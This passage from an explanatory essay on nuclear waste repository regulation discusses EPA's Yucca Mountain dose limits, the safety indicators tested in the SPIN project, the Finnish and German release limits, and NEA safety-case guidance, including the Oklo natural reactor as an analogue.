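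The judges added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted for policy reasons. Some commenters thought this meant EPA could keep the original 10,000-year period by explaining it better, but EPA chose to extend it, though only for the limits on individual dose and human intrusion. The separate groundwater limits, which the academy had not addressed, still apply for only 10,000 years.

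### Criteria that change with time

EPA's 2008 rule covers a million years. It limits the dose to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. EPA justified the higher limit mainly by the growing uncertainty, which it tried to measure.

It used a simplified model of the site that left out the drip shields and some other engineered parts. It let just enough waste packages fail to give an average dose of 15 millirem at 10,000 years, then continued the calculation to the time of the peak dose with no further failures. Over that period, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the dose grew about a hundredfold.

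This leaves out uncertainty about when the remaining packages will fail, which EPA considered the most important unknown, so the true growth could be larger. It could also be smaller if the gap is a difference rather than a ratio, which EPA's summary does not specify. Some of the growth may then reflect only higher doses, since a tenfold rise in every dose also makes the differences between them ten times larger.

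Even if the hundredfold figure is right, it does not show that the limit should go up, because greater uncertainty could equally be a reason to lower it and leave more room for error. EPA took the 100 millirem figure from the limit that many countries already place on a person's exposure to all regulated sources together, not from the spread. It gave the whole allowance to the repository because other sources in the area are negligible today, although commenters objected that new ones might appear.

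Robert Fri, who had chaired the academy's panel, gave a better argument in personal testimony to the Senate in 2006. He said the choice of period and the choice of person were "intimately connected". EPA's hypothetical person is always at the worst spot, however late the peak dose comes. The panel had preferred a less pessimistic approach that took probability into account. For example, if there were a one-in-ten chance that anyone would be using the most contaminated water at the peak, the expected dose would be a tenth of the dose from EPA's method. Fri thought that keeping both this person and the 15-millirem limit for a million years risked "excessive conservatism", though he offered no opinion on what the later limit should be.

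Many commenters thought a higher limit was unfair to future generations. The ICRP's basic principle is that future generations should have at least as much protection as people today. EPA replied that the models cannot easily distinguish doses that close together over hundreds of thousands of years. But a model that cannot distinguish 15 millirem from 100 probably cannot distinguish 100 from 670 either, so EPA's reply is an argument against relying on any precise limit.

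Weiss and colleagues keep the ICRP's 0.3-millisievert criterion for the distant future but warn that applying it strictly may be inappropriate. In Publication 81, the ICRP allows calculated doses to exceed the criterion at late times, which it describes as accounting for uncertainty rather than reducing protection. EPA could not easily do the same because it saw its task as setting a limit rather than a target, so it raised the limit instead.

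Other countries had already tried several approaches, which EPA described in 2008:

| Country and date of text | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2001 | 0.1 millisievert a year for as long as human exposure is "adequately predictable", and at least several thousand years | Limits on the radioactivity released, with no dose limit |
| Sweden, 1998 | Quantitative analysis of effects on health and the environment for 1,000 years | Assessment of various ways the repository and its surroundings might develop |
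| France, 1991 | A limit of 0.25 millisievert a year for at least 10,000 years | The same figure as a reference value, with more qualitative assessment |

These texts are now at least 25 years old, so they show the range of approaches but may not reflect what each country requires today. In 2008, Switzerland was the only other country EPA knew of with a numerical standard that applied for as long as a million years.

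Finland's approach fits best with the idea that a dose is only an indicator. Its regulator applies a dose limit only for as long as it can predict much about the people who might be exposed, and after that regulates what leaves the repository. France keeps the dose limit for later periods but makes it less binding, which is close to the ICRP's position. The US rule is unusual in keeping a strict dose limit throughout.

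### Why should a limit decide?

Under a strict limit, a repository could pass with a calculated dose of 99 millirem and fail with 101. That distinction is hard to defend if neither figure is a prediction. EPA warned that results with several significant digits are misleading, and that neither of two projected doses is "an unqualified representation of reality".

One defence of dose estimates is that they can rank designs even when the imaginary person receiving the dose is quite unrealistic. Every design is assessed with the same assumptions about water and diet, which multiply its releases by much the same factor. If one design releases half as much as another, and both leak the same mix of radionuclides, its dose will be half as large whatever people eat or drink.

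This works less well for comparing a dose with a fixed limit, because assuming a different volume of well water could turn 50 millirem into 500. The limit has a clear meaning only together with the conventions for calculating the dose. The regulator should therefore settle both before it sees the applicant's results, and reconsider them together, as Fri suggested.

A ranking also cannot show that the best design is good enough. Slides on the ICRP's system, published by the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), describe the designer's task as comparing the protection each option offers and then judging whether the chosen level is acceptable. That judgment needs a reference point, and a published limit lets applicants and opponents know in advance what it is.

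A limit can also help test the analysts' understanding. EPA expects the NRC to examine the data, assumptions and models even if the average dose is far below the limit. An unexpected result near a limit gives people a reason to look for an error, as DOE and EPA did with the one high curve at WIPP.

The main criticism is that a legal limit encourages people to treat the number as a prediction, and EPA's own rule shows how easily this happens. EPA converted 100 millirem a year into a yearly risk of fatal cancer and compared it with the risks that other regulations allow. It then cautioned against viewing the standard "through a strict risk perspective", but readers could easily remember the risk figure and overlook the caution.

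EPA also compared long-term doses with long-range weather forecasts, which are less accurate, so confidence in them has to come from the underlying science. The comparison makes the doses seem more reliable than they are, because weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right and can improve their models, which nobody will be able to do for a dose in the year 500,000.

Regulators can give the calculated dose less weight in their decisions. The IAEA's guide to safety cases says that a dose below the criterion is not enough for approval, because the applicant must also show, for example, that safety does not depend on a single barrier. A dose above the criterion in some unlikely circumstances does not have to mean rejection either. The UK government went further in a 1995 policy paper on radioactive waste, which the Environment Agency quoted in guidance on low- and intermediate-level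 waste. The government considered it inappropriate to accept or reject a facility based on a fixed limit for the risk after control of the site ends, and preferred a risk target for designers.

The US rule follows only half of the IAEA's advice. A low average dose does not guarantee a licence for Yucca Mountain, but an average above the limit would rule one out. This strictness is useful because a regulator allowed to excuse 101 millirem for good reasons could use the same discretion to excuse 500 without them. Opponents can also challenge a breach of a limit in court more easily than a poor judgment about a target.

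For the repository DOE described, the choice between a limit and a target would probably make no difference, because the calculated doses were far below the limits. If the calculated dose were 90 millirem, the decision could depend on how many farms the NRC had assumed in Amargosa Valley.

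## What can be measured besides dose?

The number of farms the NRC assumes in Amargosa Valley changes the calculated dose, but not the amount of radioactivity that leaves the rock. Analysts can therefore avoid much of the guesswork about future people by stopping the calculation earlier, for example where contaminated groundwater reaches the surface. The result then depends on corrosion, chemistry and the flow of water through rock. Scientists can study these now, though they are also uncertain.

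Most national regulations set their criteria in terms of dose or risk, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency noted in 2004, so other quantities usually supplement the dose instead of replacing it. In 1994 the IAEA published TECDOC-767, a technical document on safety indicators for different time frames. *Testing of Safety and Performance Indicators (SPIN)* (Becker, Buhmann and colleagues, 2002) reported a systematic test sponsored by the European Commission, and the IAEA returned to the subject in TECDOC-1372 in 2003. A later European project, PAMINA, proposed common definitions, and in 2012 the Nuclear Energy Agency reviewed the field in *Indicators in the Safety Case*.

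### Safety indicators and performance indicators

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories (INTESC)* (2009) reproduces PAMINA's definitions of safety and performance indicators. A safety indicator measures how well the whole repository protects something, such as human health or groundwater, and analysts compare it with a reference value proved, or commonly considered, to be safe. A performance indicator measures how well the repository or one of its parts works, and analysts can use it to compare parts or designs. A waste container's lifetime is a performance indicator. A container that lasts 1,000 years is better than one that lasts 100, but neither figure shows whether the repository is safe.

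Many indicators of both kinds use radiotoxicity, which is the dose people would receive if they swallowed all of the material in question. Analysts multiply the activity of each radionuclide by a standard dose coefficient and add the results. The unit is the sievert, or 1,000 millisieverts. If s is the activity of a radionuclide that leaves the rock in a year and D is its coefficient, the radiotoxicity flux from the rock is:

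F = s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + …

If that flux mixes into V cubic metres of water a year, the radiotoxicity concentration in the water is:

C = F / V

To convert the concentration, C, to a dose, analysts also need to know what people drink, eat and farm. The concentration therefore doesn't depend on assumptions about how people live, and the flux doesn't depend on those or on assumptions about how much water dilutes the release. A Spanish study and a German study in the SPIN project both had a peak flux of 1.6 sieverts a year. The Spanish analysts assumed dilution in a river carrying 1 million cubic metres a year, and the German analysts assumed an aquifer carrying 8 million, so the Spanish concentration was eight times higher.

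### What SPIN tested

Becker and colleagues selected seven safety indicators and fourteen performance indicators, and calculated most of them for four existing assessments of repositories in granite: ENRESA-2000 (Spain), SPA-GRS (Germany), Kristallin-I (Switzerland) and TILA-99 (Finland). The Swiss study covered vitrified waste, which is reprocessing waste set in glass, and the other three covered spent fuel. Becker and colleagues recommended three of the safety indicators, and wanted analysts to calculate all three for every period but give each one more weight in a different period. Doses and concentrations below are in microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert).

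| Indicator | Reference value | Highest results in the four studies | Preferred period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 100 to 300 microsieverts a year | About 0.001 to 10 | The first several thousand years |
| Radiotoxicity concentration in water people use | 20 microsieverts per cubic metre | 0.0037 to 1.6 | From several thousand to several tens of thousands of years |
| Radiotoxicity flux from the rock | 60 sieverts a year | 0.00033 to 1.6 | Hundreds of thousands of years and more |

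As long as analysts can say something about how people will live, dose comes first because it is the most direct measure of harm. Analysts can predict rivers and aquifers somewhat further ahead than people's habits, but these eventually change too, and flux then becomes the most useful of the three measures.

The lowest results come from the Finnish study, which modelled a single failed canister out of about 1,400. If all of them had failed in the same way, the calculated flux would have been about 0.46 sieverts a year instead of 0.00033, still far below the reference value.

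The other four safety indicators were less useful. Two added up releases over time, which added little information beyond the flux, and nobody had a reference value for the totals that was clearly linked to safety. The remaining two compared each radionuclide with its own reference value, such as a natural level or a regulator's limit. Such values are hard to develop for radionuclides that do not occur in nature, and the team could not calculate one of the two indicators. For the other, it used Finland's release limits.

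### What each barrier does

Performance indicators can show why the calculated dose is low. One such indicator compares the time a radionuclide takes to cross a barrier with its half-life. If the crossing takes t years and the half-life is T years, the fraction that survives is roughly 2^(−t/T). After ten half-lives, less than a thousandth is left.

Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years. The Spanish analysts calculated that it would take 39,000 years to cross the rock, so less than 1 per cent would survive. In the Finnish study it would take about 470 years, and 94 per cent would survive. Iodine-129 has a half-life of 15.7 million years. Only 0.3 per cent of it would decay during the longest crossing in the four studies, about 71,000 years in the Swiss one, so rock that delays iodine can postpone a dose without preventing it.

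Container lifetimes need more care because the analysts in these studies assumed them rather than calculating them. They used about 1,000 years in the German and Swiss studies, 1,300 in the Spanish one and 10,000 in the main Finnish case. In a second Finnish case, the canister had a small hole from the start, and people could receive a dose within 100 years.

The fraction of the waste that each barrier retains is easy to explain to the public, but it depends on what the analyst counts. In the Spanish study, the radiotoxicity that escaped over ten million years was less than a millionth of what the repository held at closure. In the four studies, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the radiotoxicity that still existed after ten million years had reached the surface environment. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first credits the barriers with the decay of most of the original radiotoxicity,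 which would have happened wherever the waste was.

A total can also hide the radionuclides that matter most. In the Finnish study, only 1.5 millionths of the failed canister's radiotoxicity escaped within a million years, but 98 per cent of its iodine-129 did.

These indicators are better suited to comparing parts of the same repository. At Morsleben, a German repository in a former salt mine, analysts estimated that less than 0.1 per cent of the radiotoxicity in one group of sealed disposal areas would ever leave them, while up to 10 per cent could leave the worst of the unsealed areas. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls this percentage a very illustrative indicator. A designer could use it to decide where another seal would help.

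### Spent fuel and the ore it came from

Many people have heard that spent fuel eventually becomes no more toxic than the uranium ore used to make it. The SPIN data are enough to check roughly when this happens.

The Spanish repository would hold 6,640 tonnes of spent fuel (counting only the heavy metal), with an initial radiotoxicity of 797 billion sieverts, or about 120 million sieverts per tonne. SPIN's coefficients give a radiotoxicity of about 32,000 sieverts for a tonne of natural uranium, including the radioactive elements it decays into. It takes about eight tonnes of natural uranium to make a tonne of typical enriched fuel, so the ore used for each tonne of fuel has a radiotoxicity of about 250,000 sieverts. The spent fuel is therefore initially nearly 500 times as radiotoxic as the ore used to make it.

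After the first several thousand years, much of the remaining radiotoxicity comes from plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,100 years. Suppose a tonne of fuel contains 5 kilograms of it, with a radiotoxicity of about 2.9 million sieverts. The plutonium-239 alone falls to the level of the ore after:

t = 24,100 × log₂(2,900,000 / 250,000) ≈ 85,000 years

Other radionuclides keep the total higher, so the real crossover is later. Commonly quoted times range from about 100,000 to a few hundred thousand years.

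Estimates of when the crossover occurs differ partly because analysts choose different amounts of ore. Comparing a tonne of fuel with one tonne of natural uranium, instead of eight, delays the crossover by three more halvings, or at least another 72,000 years. Leaving out the elements that uranium decays into would have an even larger effect, because the ore would appear about 55 times less toxic. The type of waste matters too. Reprocessing had removed most of the plutonium from the vitrified waste in the Swiss study, leaving about 4.5 million sieverts for each tonne of fuel reprocessed. This waste starts out only about 18 times as toxic as the ore, so it reaches the crossover much sooner.

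The comparison gives a rough idea of how long the hazard lasts and shows that the waste does not stay equally dangerous forever. But the radiotoxicity of buried waste does not show how much of it will escape. Iodine-129 makes up about a millionth of the initial radiotoxicity in the Finnish canister, yet it accounts for about two thirds of the radiotoxicity that escapes within a million years. The total could therefore fall below that of the ore without changing the amount of iodine in someone's well.

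The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency says that comparing a repository's hazard with that of an ore body only relates the hazard to something familiar, and does not imply that ore bodies are free of risk. A repository also puts the material in a different place and chemical form from the original ore. An applicant who uses this comparison therefore still needs a separate argument about releases.

### Release limits in Finland and Germany

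Finland and Germany have written indicators of this kind into their rules. WIPP's limit on total releases over 10,000 years is a US example.

Finland limits the activity of named radionuclides that may pass from the rock into the surface environment each year. Becker and colleagues list the limits from the regulator's older Guide YVL 8.4, in gigabecquerels (billions of radioactive decays per second):

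| Radionuclides | Limit, gigabecquerels a year |
|---|---|
| Long-lived, alpha-emitting isotopes of radium, thorium, protactinium, plutonium, americium and curium | 0.03 |
| Selenium-79, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, long-lived uranium isotopes | 0.3 |
| Niobium-94, tin-126 | 1 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 |
| Zirconium-93 | 10 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 |
| Palladium-107, samarium-151 | 100 |

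As at WIPP, the applicant divides each release by its own limit and adds the results, and the total must stay below 1. The applicant may average releases over up to 1,000 years. These release limits apply after several thousand years, when the Finnish dose limit no longer applies. The current *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* still has a chapter on limiting radiation exposure and releases.

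When the SPIN team applied these limits to all four studies, the German one scored above 1, although its dose was well below the German limit. Finland's regulator had worked out the limits for its own site, so this score doesn't show that the German design was unsafe. The German study assumed 80 times as much diluting water as the Finnish one, which lowers the dose but not the release.

The Finnish limits still depend partly on assumptions about people. The regulator derived the limits partly from natural flows of radioactivity and partly from models of how people and the environment near the site might be exposed. Becker and colleagues concluded that this limits what the test adds to a dose calculation. The test still has a practical advantage, because the regulator makes those assumptions once, before it sees the applicant's results, and the applicant cannot adjust them.

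Germany regulates the fraction of the waste that may escape. Under section 4 of the Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit's *Verordnung über Sicherheitsanforderungen an die Endlagerung hochradioaktiver Abfälle* (2020), the applicant has to examine the expected development of the repository over one million years. It has to show that the essential barriers would let out no more than:

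- one part in 10,000 of the original radionuclides in total, and
- one part in a billion in any year.

Both limits apply to the mass of the radionuclides and to the number of atoms, and both include decay products. The essential barriers are normally a zone of rock around the waste, but in crystalline rock they can be engineered. A repository that leaked at the maximum yearly rate would use up its million-year allowance in 100,000 years, so the yearly limit mainly prevents the release from coming in a short burst.

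Neither limit accounts for toxicity. Nearly all the radioactive atoms in spent fuel are uranium, and a mobile radionuclide such as iodine-129 makes up only a small share. The Finnish data in SPIN imply about 200 grams of iodine-129 per tonne of fuel, or roughly one atom in 2,700. If only iodine-129 escaped, the German limit would allow about a quarter of it out. An earlier draft published by the environment ministry, BMUV, limited only mass and would have allowed about half. Counting atoms as well makes the rule stricter for light radionuclides like iodine.

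The German environmental group BUND objected to the draft in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf zu Sicherheitsanforderungen und Sicherheitsuntersuchungen* (2019). It wanted the ordinance to make complete containment the goal, cut both fractions by a factor of 100, and set strict containment requirements for less likely developments too. The ministry kept its figures. For developments that are possible but not expected, the ordinance only requires the repository to keep working as intended and sets no numerical limit on the fraction released.

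A separate dose test covers some of what the fractions don't measure. The applicant must estimate the extra dose to individuals "als Indikator" (as an indicator), assuming today's living conditions throughout. The dose must not exceed about 10 microsieverts a year for expected developments and 100 for less likely ones. The two tests complement each other because the fractions measure containment without assumptions about people, and the dose gives the most weight to the most harmful radionuclides.

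The ministry also reworded the applicant's burden. The draft required the applicant to prove ("nachzuweisen") that releases would stay within the limits, but the final text requires it to examine and set this out ("zu prüfen und darzustellen"). This resembles the US decision not to require proof, though it is unclear whether the new wording changes how much evidence the regulator will expect.

### Is a natural level a safe level?

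A natural reference value can reassure people only if the natural level is itself acceptable, and natural levels vary widely. Uranium in samples of deep Finnish groundwater ranged from less than 0.01 to 643 micrograms per litre, with a median of 0.68. By SPIN's method, someone who drank two litres a day of the water with the most uranium would receive about 15 millisieverts a year, or 100 times the limit for Yucca Mountain's first 10,000 years. That estimate is probably too high, because the method assumes that the water carries all of uranium's longer-lived decay products in full, but the uranium level in that water would still be a poor standard for safety.

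Becker and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging typical values instead of using the highest ones. Anyone can also check the result against a dose, since drinking two litres a day of water at SPIN's reference concentration would give about 15 microsieverts a year, a tenth of that Yucca Mountain limit. This low dose is a better reason to accept the reference value than the fact that it is natural, although calculating the dose brings back an assumption about how much people drink.

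The reference value for flux is harder to defend. The team averaged estimates of the natural radioactivity that groundwater carries out of two kinds of crystalline rock, 26 and 93 sieverts a year, to get about 60. These figures are for an area of 200 square kilometres, so the average is 0.3 sieverts a year per square kilometre. The peak flux in the Spanish and German studies, 1.6 sieverts a year, equals the natural flux from about 5 square kilometres. A critic could argue that the comparison should cover only the ground directly above the repository, and that for a small repository the peak flux in both studies exceeded the natural level.

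Scientists can't measure such a flux directly either, so they usually calculate it from measured concentrations and assumptions about how groundwater flows today. Becker and colleagues admitted that comparing a flux calculated this way with its reference value adds nothing to comparing concentrations. They described all their natural reference values as indicative and did not want regulators to use them as limits.

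A regulator could reasonably ask for a local comparison, with the area and method fixed before the applicant calculates its releases. If the repository would add only a few per cent to the natural radioactivity in local groundwater, and people already drink that water without receiving a high dose, the comparison is fairly strong evidence that the addition is small. The evidence is much weaker if the applicant chose the most radioactive groundwater it could find.

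### Several results from one model

Analysts usually calculate dose, concentration and flux from the same model of how radionuclides leave the waste and cross the rock. In the Finnish study, people received a dose only by drinking, so the dose was always half a cubic metre multiplied by the concentration. If the model had underestimated the release by a factor of 100, both numbers would have been 100 times too low. Passing a test on concentration as well as dose therefore gives little extra assurance about the model.

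Flux and concentration are meant to address doubts about people and surface water, and they do so even if they share every error in the model of the rock. If the flux is acceptable, an opponent cannot dismiss the result just by arguing that the applicant chose a convenient diet or a large river.

Performance indicators can also expose errors that don't show up in the final dose. In the German study, the flow of uranium-238 out of the waste packages became negative between about 400,000 and 2 million years, meaning that uranium was moving back into them. The analysts had limited how much uranium could dissolve in the water inside the packages, but not in the water of the surrounding clay. The decay of plutonium-242 then produced more uranium in the clay water than the package water could hold. Uranium contributed very little to the dose, so someone who looked only at the dose would probably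 have missed the error.

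## What lines of argument does international guidance accept?

Calculating several indicators from the same model does little to reassure someone who doubts that model. International guidance therefore calls for a safety case, which combines calculations with other kinds of evidence. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has done most to develop the idea. NEA's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) defines a safety case as "a formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" that supports the developer's claim of safety, partly with numbers.

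### From a calculation to a case

In the 1990s, specialists argued about whether anyone could validate a repository model, that is, show that it predicts what really happens. NEA's *Confidence in the Long-term Safety of Deep Geological Repositories* (1999) repeats the main objection that a repository and its surroundings are an open system that nobody can characterise completely, so nobody can fully describe how it will change. NEA responded with a framework for the measures assessors use to evaluate, increase and communicate confidence.

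An NEA working group also collected the arguments that waste organisations and regulators were using. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the group sorted them by whether they supported the disposal system, the data, the models or the assessment as a whole. The sorting matters because some arguments, such as the presence of several independent barriers, give reason to think the repository will work, while others, such as a good system for tracking data, give reason to think only that the analysts used the numbers they meant to use.

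By 2004 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) was using "safety case" for the whole collection of arguments and evidence. Its guidance that year said that several lines of evidence could "compensate for shortcomings in any single argument". The 2013 edition repeats this in its summary, but its main text says only that several lines of evidence avoid over-reliance on one argument. NEA also became less keen on pessimistic assumptions. The 2004 edition called such conservatism "greatly to be preferred to optimism", but the 2013 edition dropped those words. Both editions warn that people may take conservatism as a sign that the analysts lack knowledge.

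In 2011 the IAEA made the safety case part of SSR-5, its safety requirements for disposal. Under SSR-5, which the NEA reproduces, the safety case must include the results of the safety assessment, and supporting evidence and reasoning about how robust and reliable the facility is. It may also include more general arguments about disposal. A year later the IAEA published SSG-23, a guide to preparing and reviewing safety cases.

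### The four elements

NEA's guidance divides a safety case into four elements:

- The safety strategy explains how the developer will manage the work, choose a site and design, and assess safety.
- The assessment basis is the description of the repository, the scientific data, and the models and computer codes.
- The evidence, analyses and arguments include the dose calculation and everything offered in support of it.
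- The synthesis draws these together and states how confident the author is.

For a copper canister, for example, the strategy might be to put a long-lived metal container in rock whose water contains no oxygen. The assessment basis would include measurements of the groundwater and data on how copper corrodes. Analysts would use these to estimate the canister's lifetime, and the author would have to judge whether that estimate and the other evidence are good enough to go ahead.

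The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency allows a strong argument to make up for a weaker one, but it does not allow the same trade-off among the three parts of the strategy (management, siting and design, and assessment). Each part has to be sound, so an excellent computer model would not make up for a badly chosen site.

### Calculations, large and small

The dose or risk calculation remains the most prominent part of most safety cases. It can show that a repository would comply if the model, inputs and assumptions about people are acceptable, but it cannot test a process that the analysts left out.

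Simpler calculations are easier to check. The NEA lists three kinds: thermodynamic arguments about whether a reaction can happen, kinetic arguments about how fast it goes, and mass-balance arguments about how far it can go before a reactant runs out.

Corrosion by sulphide gives a good example of the last kind. Deep groundwater can contain sulphide, which attacks copper, and each unit of sulphide uses up two of copper. A Finnish canister has about five centimetres of copper. For each square metre:

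copper = 0.05 m³ × 8,960 kg/m³ ≈ 448 kg ≈ 7,050 moles

sulphide needed = 7,050 / 2 ≈ 3,500 moles

Suppose a litre of groundwater contains 0.0001 moles of sulphide (about 3 milligrams), and each square metre of copper reacts with all the sulphide in one litre a year. At that rate, the water would take about 35 million years to corrode through the copper. A critic can check this calculation on paper without having to trust anyone's computer code.

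But the calculation assumes that the corrosion is even. If it were all concentrated on one thousandth of the surface, water would get through in 35,000 years. The supply of sulphide is also uncertain, because microbes can produce more of it and water would reach the canister faster if the surrounding clay washed away. The result is a bound only if the analyst can justify the assumptions about how much sulphide reaches the canister and how evenly the surface corrodes.

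Thermodynamic arguments can also be challenged. Researchers in Stockholm reported that copper corrodes in pure water without oxygen, although standard thermodynamic data predict no more than a trace of corrosion. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result. A Swedish court still advised the government in 2018 that it needed more evidence about the canisters before approving a repository of much the same design, and the government did not approve it until 2022.

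### What the site has already been through

Old groundwater can show how water has moved through a site over a period as long as the one the regulator cares about. In dense clay, dissolved salt may move only by diffusion, the slow spreading of a substance through still water. If so, its concentration forms a smooth curve across the clay layer, and flowing water would distort the curve. The time the curve takes to form is roughly the square of the distance divided by the diffusion coefficient. For 50 metres of clay and a plausible coefficient of 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second:

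t ≈ 50² / 10⁻¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹³ seconds ≈ 800,000 years

Such a curve is good evidence that little water flowed through the clay during those 800,000 years. It is probably the best substitute for a long test, because it concerns the actual rock at full scale. But it doesn't cover the effects of the repository itself, because the clay had not yet been tunnelled through or heated by spent fuel.

Evidence from a site's history can also count against an applicant, as chlorine-36 did at Yucca Mountain. The NEA wants a safety case to discuss both favourable and unfavourable evidence.

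NEA's example is the Gorleben salt dome in Germany. Investigators concluded from brine, trapped gas and bromine in the salt that the inner part had not interacted with outside water for more than 200 million years. They also estimated that groundwater dissolves less than 40 metres of the dome in a million years. In a salt mine, they studied how the damaged rock around a 90-year-old tunnel was sealing itself. Yet in 2020 Germany's waste company, BGE, dropped Gorleben from its search for a site, partly because the rock above the dome gave too little protection. The findings about the inner salt may well have been right, but they did not cover the rest of the site.

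### Oklo, a natural reactor

The best-known natural analogue is the Oklo uranium deposit in Gabon. In 1972 analysts at a French enrichment plant noticed that uranium from Oklo contained 0.717 per cent uranium-235 instead of the usual 0.720. Other samples from the mine contained far less. Investigators concluded that the missing uranium-235 had undergone fission about two billion years ago.

This was possible because uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238 and was once more common. Working back from today's ratio of 0.00725, with half-lives of 704 million and 4,468 million years:

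ratio = 0.00725 × 2^(2,000/704) / 2^(2,000/4,468) ≈ 0.038

Uranium-235 made up about 3.7 per cent of natural uranium at the time, close to its share in modern reactor fuel. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction, and the natural reactors ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. They produced plutonium and the same kinds of fission products as a power station.

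The plutonium decayed long ago, but geochemists can still work out where much of this material went. Ordinary neodymium, for instance, is about 27 per cent neodymium-142, while fission produces almost none of that isotope. Investigators could therefore use the mixture of isotopes in each sample to estimate how much neodymium came from fission and how far it had moved. Most of the uranium, plutonium and neodymium stayed in or very close to the reactor zones, but much of the caesium, strontium and iodine escaped.

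Oklo is strong evidence that uranium oxide in wet rock can hold on to plutonium until it decays, without a canister. For plutonium-239, that takes about 250,000 years, after which less than a thousandth remains. But several differences limit what an applicant can infer:

- Clay, organic matter and a lack of oxygen helped keep the uranium at Oklo from dissolving. Finland's deep bedrock also lacks oxygen, but the tunnels at Yucca Mountain would be above the water table and exposed to air, in which uranium oxide dissolves more easily.
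- Fuel from a power reactor has undergone more intense fission than the Oklo ore, and it is cracked. Some of its iodine and caesium collects in gaps, where water can quickly wash it out.
- Miners find only the deposits that survived. Oklo shows that uranium can stay in place for two billion years, but not how often it does.
- The measurements show that iodine left, but don't fix when or how fast. An analyst can't get a release rate for the first 10,000 years from them.

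The loss of iodine matters most because iodine-129 dominated the calculated release in the Finnish study in the SPIN project. Oklo therefore gives the most reassurance about plutonium, which contributes little to that release, and none about iodine-129. The plutonium evidence is still useful, because a critic might reasonably doubt that plutonium would stay in place.

Oklo also can't support claims about parts it never had, such as a copper canister, so applicants need other analogues for those. NEA mentions natural deposits as evidence for the stability of bentonite, the swelling clay that many designs put around the waste.

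### Tests and barriers

Laboratory tests give the corrosion rates and chemical data that the other arguments rely on. Their weakness is that results from years of testing must be extrapolated to millennia. Underground laboratories add tests in real rock at a realistic scale. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes laboratories at possible repository sites from those in similar rock elsewhere. Engineers can use either kind to show that they can dig the tunnels, place the clay and build the seals, but tests at another site provide less information about the fractures and groundwater at the proposed one.

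NEA also recommends letting the public visit these laboratories, because seeing the work can increase people's confidence. It probably can, but visitors learn more about whether the builders are competent than about what condition the canisters will be in after 50,000 years.

A robust design leaves less to predict. Its features are simple and well understood, and it is not very sensitive to problems that might arise. Nuclear Engineering International describes three ways to examine a system with several barriers: measure how well each barrier works in a given scenario, follow how each changes over time, and calculate what happens if one or more works less well than expected.

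A Belgian study, SAFIR 2, distinguished protective functions that operate only if others fail from functions that might help but are too uncertain to count on. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls the first kind latent and the second reserve. This distinction lets an applicant tell the regulator about a possible benefit without using it to meet the limit. But counting barriers proves little if the same event could damage several of them. In the Finnish design, clay protects the copper canister from sulphide, so losing the clay would also weaken the canister.

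### Quality control and independent review

Some of the accepted arguments concern the people who prepared the case. One is their quality control, which covers records of where each number came from, checks on computer codes, and inspection of canisters and seals. It can catch mistakes like the wrong input files in DOE's 2004 calculations for WIPP, but a perfectly documented model can still be wrong. Quality control is also the main reason to believe that the repository will match its design, since a calculation that assumes perfect welds is no use if the welds are bad.

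Independent reviewers can question the model itself. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wants them to ask about the underlying science as well as the codes, for example why the analysts chose certain processes and ranges of values.

In Switzerland, a regulator's review changed the outcome. Nagra proposed studying two regions in detail, Jura East and Zurich North-East, and dropping a third, North of Lägern. The nuclear safety inspectorate, ENSI, reviewed the proposal and concluded that Nagra should keep investigating North of Lägern. The government agreed in 2018, and in 2022 Nagra chose North of Lägern as the best site for the repository.

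Review is also limited because reviewers mostly work from evidence that the applicant collected, and they may share the applicant's training and blind spots. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they did their own calculations or had a real chance to reject the proposal.

### The statement of confidence

A safety case ends with a statement of confidence. The author, normally the developer, claims that the evidence is good enough to justify the next step, which might be to investigate a site further, build a repository or start putting waste in it. The statement covers only the author's own confidence, and NEA says the author can presume nothing about the confidence of regulators or the public.

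The statement should give the main reasons for the judgment and the limitations of the evidence. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NEA's working group also wanted authors to cite their most important conservative assumptions and any helpful processes they had left out. The group suggested addressing four likely objections directly:

- whether it is reasonable to proceed given the inherent limits of modelling;
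- whether the information gives a consistent picture;
- whether the data are complete and good enough;
- whether technical experts disagreed.

The last is unusual and valuable, because applicants seldom have a reason to advertise disagreement among their own experts.

The statement supports only the next decision because the evidence should improve with each step. An early case may use generic rock properties, while a case for construction needs data from the site. If the developer cannot honestly make the statement, NEA suggests revising the assessment or the design, or reconsidering the site. After waste has been placed but before final closure, the options include removing it.

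A safety case can therefore be acceptable with some questions still open. Under SSR-5, it must identify the unresolved uncertainties, explain how they affect safety and set out how to deal with them. At an early stage, a credible research plan may be enough. By the licence application, NEA expects the developer to have dealt with any question that could undermine safety, to the degree the decision requires, and to explain why the remaining uncertainties do not undermine it.

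This works well as long as a later decision can correct an earlier one, but less well at closure, when the author has no later stage to postpone a question to. Early approvals may also become hard to reverse. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises against lightly abandoning a well-developed option for a less developed one that may have undiscovered drawbacks. That is sensible advice, but after 40 years of work on one option, almost any alternative will be less developed.

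### The limits still apply

A regulator will license a repository only if it accepts that the safety case demonstrates compliance with the applicable standards, and SSR-5 requires the assessment to compare the repository's performance with them. NEA does not use "multiple lines of evidence" to mean that evidence from uranium ore can outweigh a bad calculation. Where a country has a binding dose limit, evidence from Oklo can give the regulator a reason to believe a calculated dose below the limit, but it cannot make a dose above the limit acceptable.

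In 2004 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suggested that a less rigorous assessment of dose or risk might be acceptable for the extremely distant future, because the waste would be less hazardous by then. The agency left that suggestion out of the corresponding passage in 2013.

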